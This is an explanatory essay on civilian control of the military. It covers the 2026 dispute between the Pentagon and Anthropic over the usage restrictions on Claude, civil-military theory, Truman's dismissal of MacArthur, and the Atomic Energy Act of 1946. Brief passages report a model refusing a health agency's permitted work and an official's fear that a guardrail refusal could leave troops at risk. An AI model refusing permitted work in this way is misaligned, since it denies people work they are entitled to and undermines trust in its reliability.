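# Civilian control of technology and the limits of corporate ethics against state power in AI

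## How private AI reached the military, and the dispute of 2026

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected civilians, and officials answerable to them, have final authority over the armed forces. In the United States, the president is commander-in-chief, and a civilian secretary runs the Department of Defense under him. The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" refers to it under either name.

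A small number of private companies make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They sell it under usage policies, which are contract terms that prohibit certain uses. This is unremarkable for most customers, but when the customer is the military, it raises the question of whether the company or the elected government should decide how the armed forces may use the model in war.

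In early 2026, the Pentagon clashed over that question with Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, its two "red lines", while the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed every lawful use. When Anthropic would not agree, the government designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The litigation was still unresolved in November 2026. A district court in California had ruled largely for Anthropic in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September. Anthropic had asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of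 War*.

### How a model gets to the Pentagon

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how Claude reaches military users, because the judge had to set out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic makes a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) described the models as a response to feedback from government users and as available only to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified documents, which ordinary Claude may refuse to handle.

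Anthropic then hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors and has no further part in deployment, which takes place on machines Anthropic doesn't own. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, named the two channels for classified use: Amazon's top-secret cloud and the AI platform of Palantir, a data-analysis company with extensive Pentagon contracts.

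Before anyone uses the model in operations, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it. Testers give it prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Once installed, a Claude model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it as a software company patches an operating system. To alter its behavior, the company has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests and replaces the old one completely. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) said it could affect its models' operation for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". But a military that wants the newest models has to return to the supplier for each release and decide again whether to trust the new model.

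### Training, monitoring and the usage policy

Three layers of protection shape what a customer can do with Claude, and the Pentagon's complaints touched different ones at different times.

Anthropic uses alignment techniques in training to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, and a model trained this way may decline some requests. The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards outside the model that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced form of this monitoring, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

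The customer promises to follow the usage policy. The version that applied to Pentagon work by January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

This distinction mattered in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the commercial model, whose protections did not suit its work. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Deleting a contract clause would not by itself have stopped those refusals. Nor can a clause make a model stop in the middle of a task.

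If the Pentagon broke its promise, Anthropic could do very little by technical means. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model deployed on Pentagon systems. It also cannot view the prompts or directly see how the military uses the model. Its restrictions on Pentagon work were a "purely contractual limit". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

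These findings rest on declarations from Anthropic's own staff, which would ordinarily be a reason for caution, but the government had a strong incentive to rebut them and did not. Officials had first justified the designation partly by saying the company might have backdoors into deployed systems. By August they had moved away from that claim but kept a narrower one, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Testing with sample prompts cannot rule out every hidden behavior in a system whose inner workings nobody can fully read. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, so its remaining concern was whether it could trust this supplier.

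### From first use to the January memorandum

For more than a year there was little sign of such distrust. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) reported that Claude would be available on a Palantir system rated Impact Level 6, a grade for classified data. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions already in place.

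In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. It also made awards of the same size to Google and Elon Musk's xAI, a month after making one to OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude was already being used on classified networks through Palantir. As late as February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on those networks, or nearly the only one.

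The dispute began that fall (in September, by Anthropic's account) over GenAI.mil, a new platform. The Pentagon launched it in December to bring generative AI to its 3 million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Pentagon said Claude could go on the platform only if Anthropic dropped its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines.

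From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. The tone was respectful, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, but one early exchange went badly. Michael asked whether the ban on autonomous weapons would stand in the way if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. People familiar with the administration's side told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense. Michael later repeated his version in a court declaration. He dated the exchange to a meeting on December 4 and said the Pentagon would have had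 to call Anthropic in real time for an exception. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, but an offer to make exceptions on request could sound much like a demand for a veto, and Michael evidently understood it that way.

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon made its negotiating position general policy. In an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the military user must obey the law but not any further restrictions in the company's usage policy.

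In the same memorandum, Hegseth wanted vendors to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. He also ordered program managers to require system designs whose components can be replaced quickly, which would make any single supplier easier to drop. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic did not share this view, at least for weapons.

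### The question about Venezuela

Six days before the memorandum, on January 3, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did.

Afterwards, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Anthropic's technology, according to Scientific American. The Palantir executive took the question as disapproval, Fortune (2026) reported, and Palantir alerted the Pentagon. A senior administration official told Axios that the question caused "real concerns" because it implied Anthropic might not approve. Anthropic denied this, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners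 "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which named neither the operation nor the vendor, later noted that nothing in the record showed whether the executive was asking about Claude's fitness for the task, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic could also see little of how customers used its model, so asking a partner was one of the few ways to learn how the model had performed or whether a customer was keeping to the contract.

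The episode mattered in the Pentagon for a different reason, which Michael described on a podcast. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he wondered what would have happened if, in the next such fight, the software had gone down or a guardrail had triggered a refusal and left troops at risk. He took this concern to Hegseth, and the leadership had a "whoa moment" when they saw how much they depended on one software provider with no alternative. The concern is reasonable for a defense official, but it is about how the model is trained and about reliance on one vendor, and the clause Michael was negotiating over could settle neither.

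In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI abuses within democracies. By mid-February, newspapers were reporting both sides' positions in the dispute. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Fortune that the relationship was under review and that the nation needed partners willing to "help our warfighters win in any fight".

### The ultimatum and the refusal

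Hegseth and Amodei met in person on February 24. This account of the meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and went unchallenged in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said his many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that the models were insecure. He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

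Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its contractors. He gave separate reasons for each red line.

His argument on weapons was mainly about reliability. He supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and he thought fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets with no human involved, might one day be critical to national defense. But he wrote that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and the Pentagon had not accepted.

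He argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically assemble them into a full picture of any person's life, and can do this for very large numbers of people. In his emails to Michael, he had also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

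He also called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. He had a point but perhaps overstated it, because an organization can depend heavily on a supplier it does not trust. Michael had described roughly that position.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Officials denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported Parnell's statement that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials objected to having a company's conditions in the contract at all. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that "you can't lead tactical ops by exception" and that following the law was the department's own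 responsibility. Michael said more bluntly that an AI company could not sell to the department and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril and sided with the Pentagon, said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* that if each supplier brings its own rules, planners must ask whether an operation complies with five different companies' rules. Michael wanted several suppliers on identical terms for redundancy, and a separate list of prohibitions from each would have defeated part of that purpose.

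The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what the law forbids. That disagreement mattered even if the Pentagon did not intend the prohibited uses and even if, as Amodei said was true to Anthropic's knowledge, the restrictions had never obstructed a mission. Parnell treated mass surveillance as already illegal, while Amodei gave the example of buying and analyzing commercial data, which he said current law allows. An "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon conduct any such surveillance that was legal, including any that Congress or the courts later permitted. Anthropic's terms would prohibit it even where it was legal. The Pentagon objected that a company had put itself in a position to make that choice.

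### Exclusion

President Trump posted on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, that the country would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how its military fights and wins wars. He said that decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period.

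A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Anthropic replied that he had no statutory authority to impose such a broad ban, because a designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

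OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei wrote an angry memo to his staff the same day, accusing the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying about the agreement's terms. The memo leaked on March 4, and he apologized for its tone the next day.

The formal designation is dated March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. Hegseth relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), the Pentagon's own statute for excluding a supply chain risk, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), a broader exclusion statute. His reasons came from a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, arguing that a business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. Michael wrote that the risk rose first when Anthropic insisted on terms that went beyond the law, then when it claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which he later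 tied to the December 4 meeting, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he wrote, the company's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations. He warned that such a company might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war.

That is a serious charge, and it seems inconsistent with Michael's actions that week. On the morning of March 4, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

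Amodei (2026) answered the designation on March 5 in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a role in operational decisions and described the red lines as limits on "high-level usage areas". He said the company would supply its models at nominal cost, with engineers to support them, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

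The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Claude in a memorandum that the court dates to March 5 and Anthropic's brief dates to March 6. He gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks, and extended the ban to defense contractors through all current and future contracts. The Pentagon also canceled the agreement worth up to $200 million. In the meantime, it kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where, Ma reported, AI was helping the military identify potential targets quickly. Michael said on CNBC that the department would make exceptions for sensitive operations that still needed the model after six months.

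## What civilian control of the military requires

Hegseth and Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a company, should make military decisions, but they disagreed about what that requires of a company. That depends partly on what civilian control requires of anyone. In the United States, civilian control is more complicated than a president giving orders that everyone else carries out.

### A command divided between president and Congress

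In the 1776 Declaration of Independence, the American colonists complained that King George III had kept standing armies among them in peacetime without the consent of their legislatures. They accused him of trying to make the military "independent of and superior to the Civil power". They objected to an army that answered to the king and to nobody they had elected.

The framers built that objection into the Constitution eleven years later. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief, but Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to maintain a navy, and to make rules for governing both. Article I also prohibits Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Because the whole House of Representatives is elected every two years, each new House must decide whether to keep funding the army.

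Eight former U.S. secretaries of defense and five former chairs of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wrote in an open letter that all three branches of government share civilian control of the military (*To Support and Defend*, War on the Rocks, 2022). Operational orders run from the president through the secretary of defense to commanders in the field. Congress controls military funding and can compel officers and officials to testify, and the Senate must approve promotions to major and above. Courts can declare a military policy or order illegal. The letter is not law, and Dunlap, a retired Air Force major general, thought its principles were well-intended but needed clarification (*Return to Sender?*, 2023).

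Samuel Huntington, the political scientist whose work still dominates the subject, thought that dividing power over the military between the president and Congress was a mistake for a modern state. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (Huntington, 2012), a reprint of a 1956 article, he argued that the framers had provided for civilian control in the only form they knew, and that their provisions now obstructed it. Officers who answer to both the president and Congress can appeal from one to the other, which draws them into politics. This is a drawback, but a president Congress could not check would bring back much of what the colonists had complained about.

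### Theories of how civilians keep control

An army strong enough to defend a state could also take it over. Coups are unlikely in established democracies, where the usual difficulty is that officers know more about war than the politicians who command them and are often more trusted by the public. Civilians may then make the final choice, but from options the military has already narrowed.

Huntington gave the most influential account of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called objective control, civilians decide when and why to use force, and officers plan and conduct operations with considerable autonomy. As Brooks (2020) explains in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, Huntington expected this to produce an officer corps that was expert in the "management of violence" and stayed out of politics. Such officers would obey because they regarded obedience as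 part of their profession. He thought the military would then be politically weak but militarily strong.

Civilians can also try to control an army by filling it with their own people and values, which Huntington called subjective control. He distrusted this because civilians are never a single group, so one party, class or branch of government gains power over the army at the expense of the others, and officers get involved in the contest. When Parliament demanded civilian control in seventeenth-century England, it wanted to take power over the army from the king.

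Critics mostly attack the line that Huntington drew between military and political decisions. Brooks gives the example of President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, when General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large increase in troops. A decade later McChrystal said that the war had been the civilian leaders' responsibility and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to achieve his objectives. But the size of a force affects how long a war lasts and what it costs, so his request was political. Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and links Huntington's influence to American failures in long counterinsurgencies. That probably overstates the influence of one book. Nielsen and Liebert (2021), in *The Continuing Relevance of Morris Janowitz's The Professional Soldier*, attribute the disappointing results of those wars to many causes,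 including decisions by elected leaders, though they also think that officers need more political understanding than Huntington's idea of military expertise would give them.

They recommend the sociologist Morris Janowitz instead. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), Janowitz agreed with Huntington that officers should be professionals but wanted them to absorb many of society's values and to understand politics. He hoped the military would become a "constabulary force". The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Janowitz Citizen* quotes his definition of this as a force that is always ready to act, uses as little force as possible and seeks "viable international relations, rather than victory".

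Commentators such as the Australian Army Research Centre also associate Janowitz with the citizen-soldier, who serves as a duty of citizenship and brings civilian values into the ranks. But in *Military Mission* (1960), an extract from his work published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he predicted that the temporary citizen-soldier would matter less as weapons became more complicated, and that the country would need a fully professional force. He expected that force to remain "an integral part of the larger society", partly because it would depend on society for its technology.

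Peter Feaver, another political scientist, thought both men relied too much on officers' willingness to submit. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he borrowed principal-agent theory, which economists use to study how an employer (the principal) gets an employee (the agent) to do what the employer wants. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model could work in African democracies, explains that the military "works" when it diligently does what civilians want, and "shirks" when it pursues its own preferences instead, however energetically. For example, a general who exaggerates the cost of an operation he dislikes is shirking.

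Feaver treated the relationship as a game. Civilians first decide how closely to monitor the military. Close monitoring is burdensome, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that the greater the burden, the less intrusive the monitoring is likely to be. Officers then decide whether to work or shirk, based on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', whether anyone will notice shirking, and whether civilians will punish it. Feaver allowed for shirking that is detected but not punished, because civilians may lack the political strength to punish a general. Economists had usually assumed that punishment follows detection.

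In Feaver's account, civilians want protection from enemies and want to keep authority over the military, including authority to choose which decisions to leave to officers. Civilians therefore grant the operational autonomy Huntington described, and may take it back. Feaver also held that in a democracy civilians "have the right to be wrong". Citizens decide matters of state through their representatives, even where experts know better. Officers may argue strenuously against an order, but once civilians have decided, Feaver preferred "foolish working" to "enlightened shirking".

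The 2022 letter's signatories adopted the phrase. The right gives civilians the final decision, but they can exercise it badly. *The Right to Be Right* (Feaver, 2011) examines President George W. Bush's decision to send additional troops to Iraq, known as the surge, which his key commanders had recommended against. It concludes that following the commanders would have meant no surge, while rigidly asserting civilian supremacy might have provoked a revolt among the generals. Bush did better by overruling them without simply ignoring them.

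### Truman and MacArthur

President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of United Nations forces in Korea, in April 1951. The case is a useful test of these theories because hardly anyone doubts that MacArthur was insubordinate. After China entered the Korean War in late 1950, MacArthur wanted to bomb and blockade China, while Truman wanted to keep the fighting inside Korea because he feared starting a third world war.

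The US Army's history of the Korean War, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, concludes that MacArthur's handling of the campaign, including his failed November offensive, may have contributed to his dismissal but did not cause it. The more likely cause was his dissatisfaction with American policy in the Far East, which he expressed in public and through official channels, where he argued forcefully all winter for attacking China.

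Truman objected most strongly to what MacArthur said in public. In August 1950, MacArthur sent a veterans' organization a paper insisting that the United States keep control of Formosa (Taiwan) at any cost. Truman ordered him to withdraw it and discussed relieving him but did not do so. In December, MacArthur publicly blamed the limits on his operations for his defeat. Truman responded by ordering officials throughout the executive branch to clear public statements with the State Department or the Department of Defense. The order was aimed at MacArthur, who made further statements without clearance in February and March.

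On March 20, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that the president was about to announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement, according to documents released with Truman's statement on MacArthur's dismissal (Truman Library, 1951). Four days later, MacArthur offered to negotiate with the enemy's commanders himself and warned that a wider war could bring China to "imminent military collapse". American Heritage's *When the President fired the general* contrasts his conduct with Abraham Lincoln's Civil War instruction to General Ulysses S. Grant, which reserved political questions for the president alone.

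On April 5, Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House, released a letter in which MacArthur had written, "There is no substitute for victory." Truman wrote "Rank insubordination" in his diary the next day (Truman Library Institute, *This Day in History*, 2016). He had already decided to dismiss MacArthur but did not tell his advisers while he consulted them. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, worried that a dismissal would make it harder to get military funding through Congress, but he agreed to it after rereading two years of messages. On April 7, Truman recorded his four closest advisers' unanimous advice to dismiss MacArthur (Truman Library, 1951). The Joint Chiefs reached the same view the next day. Truman announced the dismissal on April 11. He called full debate on policy vital to a free democracy, but said that commanders must follow the policies and directives they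 receive.

Under Huntington's theory, the public campaign is the main offense, since he called military participation in politics "the antithesis of objective control". The theory is less helpful with the limits on operations. In November, MacArthur ordered the bombing of bridges over the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, although he had been instructed to stay well clear of it. That decision belonged to the president because it risked a wider war, even though choosing which bridges to bomb looks like an officer's job. MacArthur could also claim to fit Huntington's model of an officer fairly well. Arthur Larson, whose 1974 comparison of the two theorists appears in Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*, described that officer as pursuing victory "without regard to nonmilitary considerations".

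On Janowitz's account, MacArthur's whole outlook was wrong for a limited war. An officer who sought workable international relations rather than victory would have had less reason to fight Truman's policy. But MacArthur had strong political views about Asia, Europe and diplomacy, and they differed from Truman's. Educating officers in politics may help them understand the reasons for limiting a war, but it cannot guarantee that they will accept the limits.

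Feaver's model fits the sequence best. Truman's clearance order was a form of monitoring, and MacArthur's uncleared statements were shirking. MacArthur may well have expected to get away with them, since Truman had twice held back from dismissing him. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, found that whether civilians punish a disobedient officer depends on how much the issue matters to them and on whether the rest of the military supports the punishment. Both conditions held in April 1951. They derived their theory from this case and one other, so this is not independent confirmation, but it helps explain why Truman spent five days consulting people about dismissing MacArthur when he had clear legal authority to do so.

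Truman defended limited war on its merits in an address that Teaching American History reproduces as *Speech Explaining the Firing of MacArthur*. But because civilian leaders have the right to be wrong, he could have dismissed MacArthur just as legitimately if limited war had been a mistake and MacArthur had been right about China.

### What the principle does not mean

Civilian control of the military belongs to Congress as well as the president. After Truman dismissed MacArthur, two Senate committees investigated for months and heard from MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs. They concluded that the removal was within the president's constitutional powers, though its circumstances were "a shock to the national pride". Congress exercised civilian control through that inquiry, as it also does through the power over funding that had worried Marshall. A president can therefore weaken civilian control,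 even while firmly in command, by preventing Congress from finding out what the armed forces are doing. Brooks raised this concern about President Trump, who in his first term gave commanders a great deal of autonomy and made American military operations less transparent. Hegseth wrote in 2026 that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, leaving out Congress, which funds and regulates them.

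Civilian control also requires that the civilian in charge have legitimate authority. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, including a company director, but most civilians have no authority over the army. Huntington, as quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, wrote that professional officers would serve any civilian group with "legitimate authority within the state". In a democracy, that authority comes from elections and from appointment by elected officials.

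Feldman (2011), in *War and Privatization*, defends this requirement on moral grounds. A decision to use military force exposes other people to serious risks, such as retaliation against their country, and nobody should impose such risks on people who have no say in the decision. Private actors give the public no say, so only public bodies may authorize force. One of his examples is a 2004 plot by British and South African entrepreneurs to overthrow the ruler of Equatorial Guinea for its oil. If the plot had succeeded, businessmen would have directed armed men, which would not count as civilian control even though businessmen are civilians.

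Civilian control does not require soldiers to obey every order. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, not the president. The 2022 letter says that officers must carry out legal orders even when they think them unwise, but that the military must refuse illegal ones.

The duty to refuse unlawful orders is narrower in practice than it sounds. Military law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful, but under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for American military trials, orders are presumed lawful. A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it is unlawful can be punished. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley, who took part in the massacre of Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said in his defense that he had followed orders. A military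 appeals court upheld his murder conviction in 1973, approving a test based on whether a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that such an order was unlawful.

Lawyers describe orders that fail this test as manifestly unlawful. The threshold is high because it would be dangerous for every soldier to settle difficult legal questions in the middle of a battle. Harder cases are supposed to reach lawyers and senior officials before anyone issues an order, and the signatories made those leaders responsible for checking that the president's orders are legal. An officer can therefore refuse to commit a crime, but cannot refuse a lawful mission because he finds it morally objectionable.

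### Suppliers

Military suppliers do not fit easily into this framework. They have sworn no officer's oath and hold no rank, so the duty to obey lawful orders does not bind them. They hold no public office, so they have no authority to direct the armed forces. The 2022 signatories wrote that all civilians must support and defend the Constitution, even if they have not sworn an oath. But they did not list obeying the president among a private citizen's obligations, and their principles do not mention companies.

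Janowitz wrote in 1960 that complex weapons would require "a greater reliance on civilian-oriented technicians" and would weaken the boundary between the military and civilians. He was interested in how this would change the military as an organization, but did not consider what would happen if the technicians' employers attached conditions to their help.

Feldman cites an estimate that the Department of Defense relied on 5.2 million contractors in 2005, compared with 1.44 million military personnel. He would allow contractors to fill rank-and-file military jobs under proper regulation, but never to command. Commanders must be able to punish subordinates severely, for instance by imprisoning them, and he argues that only public officials should have that power. This limit on what the state may hand over to private actors does not determine what they may withhold from the state.

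Feaver's model is the easiest to extend to companies because it began with employers and employees. A contractor that promises one thing and secretly delivers another is shirking in the ordinary sense. But an officer is already an agent when the order arrives, while a company can state its conditions before it becomes one, and the government can reject them and buy elsewhere. If the government cannot buy elsewhere, the company's conditions may restrict elected leaders almost as effectively as an officer's refusal, even though the company has not disobeyed anyone. These theorists never had to decide whether that makes an AI company's usage policy a violation of civilian control. Congress faced an earlier version of the problem after the Second World War, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nuclear technology out of both private ownership and military control.

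## Civilian control of atomic energy after 1945

Theorists of civilian control wrote about how elected leaders govern soldiers, but in 1946 Congress applied the principle to a technology. The army had run the entire Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic program, under General Leslie Groves. If it kept the factories, materials and knowledge, it would have great influence over what the country did with atomic energy, even if every officer obeyed the president. In a 1948 statement, Truman defended the decision to take the program away from the army. He said that because a free society places civil authority above military power, control of atomic energy "properly belongs in civilian hands" (Truman Library, 1948).

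### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

War Department lawyers began drafting the first atomic energy bill before the war ended. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, 1945, with Truman's support. It proposed a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the program. Serving military officers could fill any of these posts. Groves testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush, who had directed wartime research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer also found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings.

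Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, objected to continued military control of research in peacetime and to the penalties for breaches of secrecy, which Atomic Archive gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine (other accounts give lower figures). They also complained in a petition that neither the commission nor the administrator would be responsible to the president or anyone else for how they enforced policy, an objection that would have applied even if every member had been a civilian.

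May allowed one day of hearings, on October 9. The physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to protest, and scientists formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The four main Manhattan Project sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations among the scientists' allies. May added a second day of hearings, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

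Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement for the May-Johnson bill on December 20. His bill provided for five full-time civilian commissioners, who would also keep the finished weapons. McMahon exaggerated the difference between the bills when he presented the choice as one between civilian and military control, since the May-Johnson bill would also have created a commission outside the army. But its critics had good reason to expect that officers would dominate that commission. Groves opposed McMahon's bill because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small. According to Atomic Archive, he also thought that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

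In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Congress made the bill's secrecy provisions much stricter. A section on the "dissemination" of information became one on its "control". Vandenberg then secured a compromise for the armed forces, a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy Departments. The commission had to consult the committee on everything the committee considered relevant to military applications. If the committee objected to something the commission did, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, who could take the matter to the president for a final decision, so only civilians could resolve the dispute.

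The Senate passed the bill by unanimous voice vote on June 1, 1946, and the House passed it by 265 to 79 on July 20. The two chambers agreed on a final text on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1. The law put atomic energy under civilian control, as the scientists had wanted, but it also made some disclosures punishable by death.

### What the Act took out of private and military hands

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (US Congress, 1946) gave the atomic program to a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could hold no other job. A military officer had to head the commission's military division, but he worked for the commissioners. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, had a right to be kept "fully and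 currently informed", so Congress shared control of the technology, as it did of the army.

The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear explosion. It also owned every plant that could make such material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private owners received compensation. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but transferring it after it was mined required a license.

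The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, again with compensation, and required inventors to report such inventions to the commission. Civilian uses could still be patented, but if the commission declared a patent to be "affected with the public interest", the commission and its licensees could use the invention without the owner's consent if they paid a reasonable royalty.

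The Act's secrecy rule reversed the usual practice, in which information is public unless an official classifies it. All data on making or using atomic weapons, or on producing fissionable material, was "restricted data" until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because the rule applied from the moment somebody had the idea, even if that person had never worked for the government.

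The president had to approve the production of bombs at least once a year, and could order the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. A private citizen who made an atomic weapon without the commission's authorization committed a crime. Therefore, no company could own the bomb and negotiate with the army over how to use it.

### Who held the bombs

The Act did not specify who could order the use of an atomic weapon. Its provisions covered custody, meaning physical possession (*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, The President and the Bomb). Truman used custody to control use. Since the military could not use weapons it did not have, civilian custody in effect kept the decision with him (*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, The President and the Bomb).

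The best account of the resulting quarrel is a declassified Pentagon study, the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978). Truman was shocked when David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, told him in April 1947 that the country had only about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

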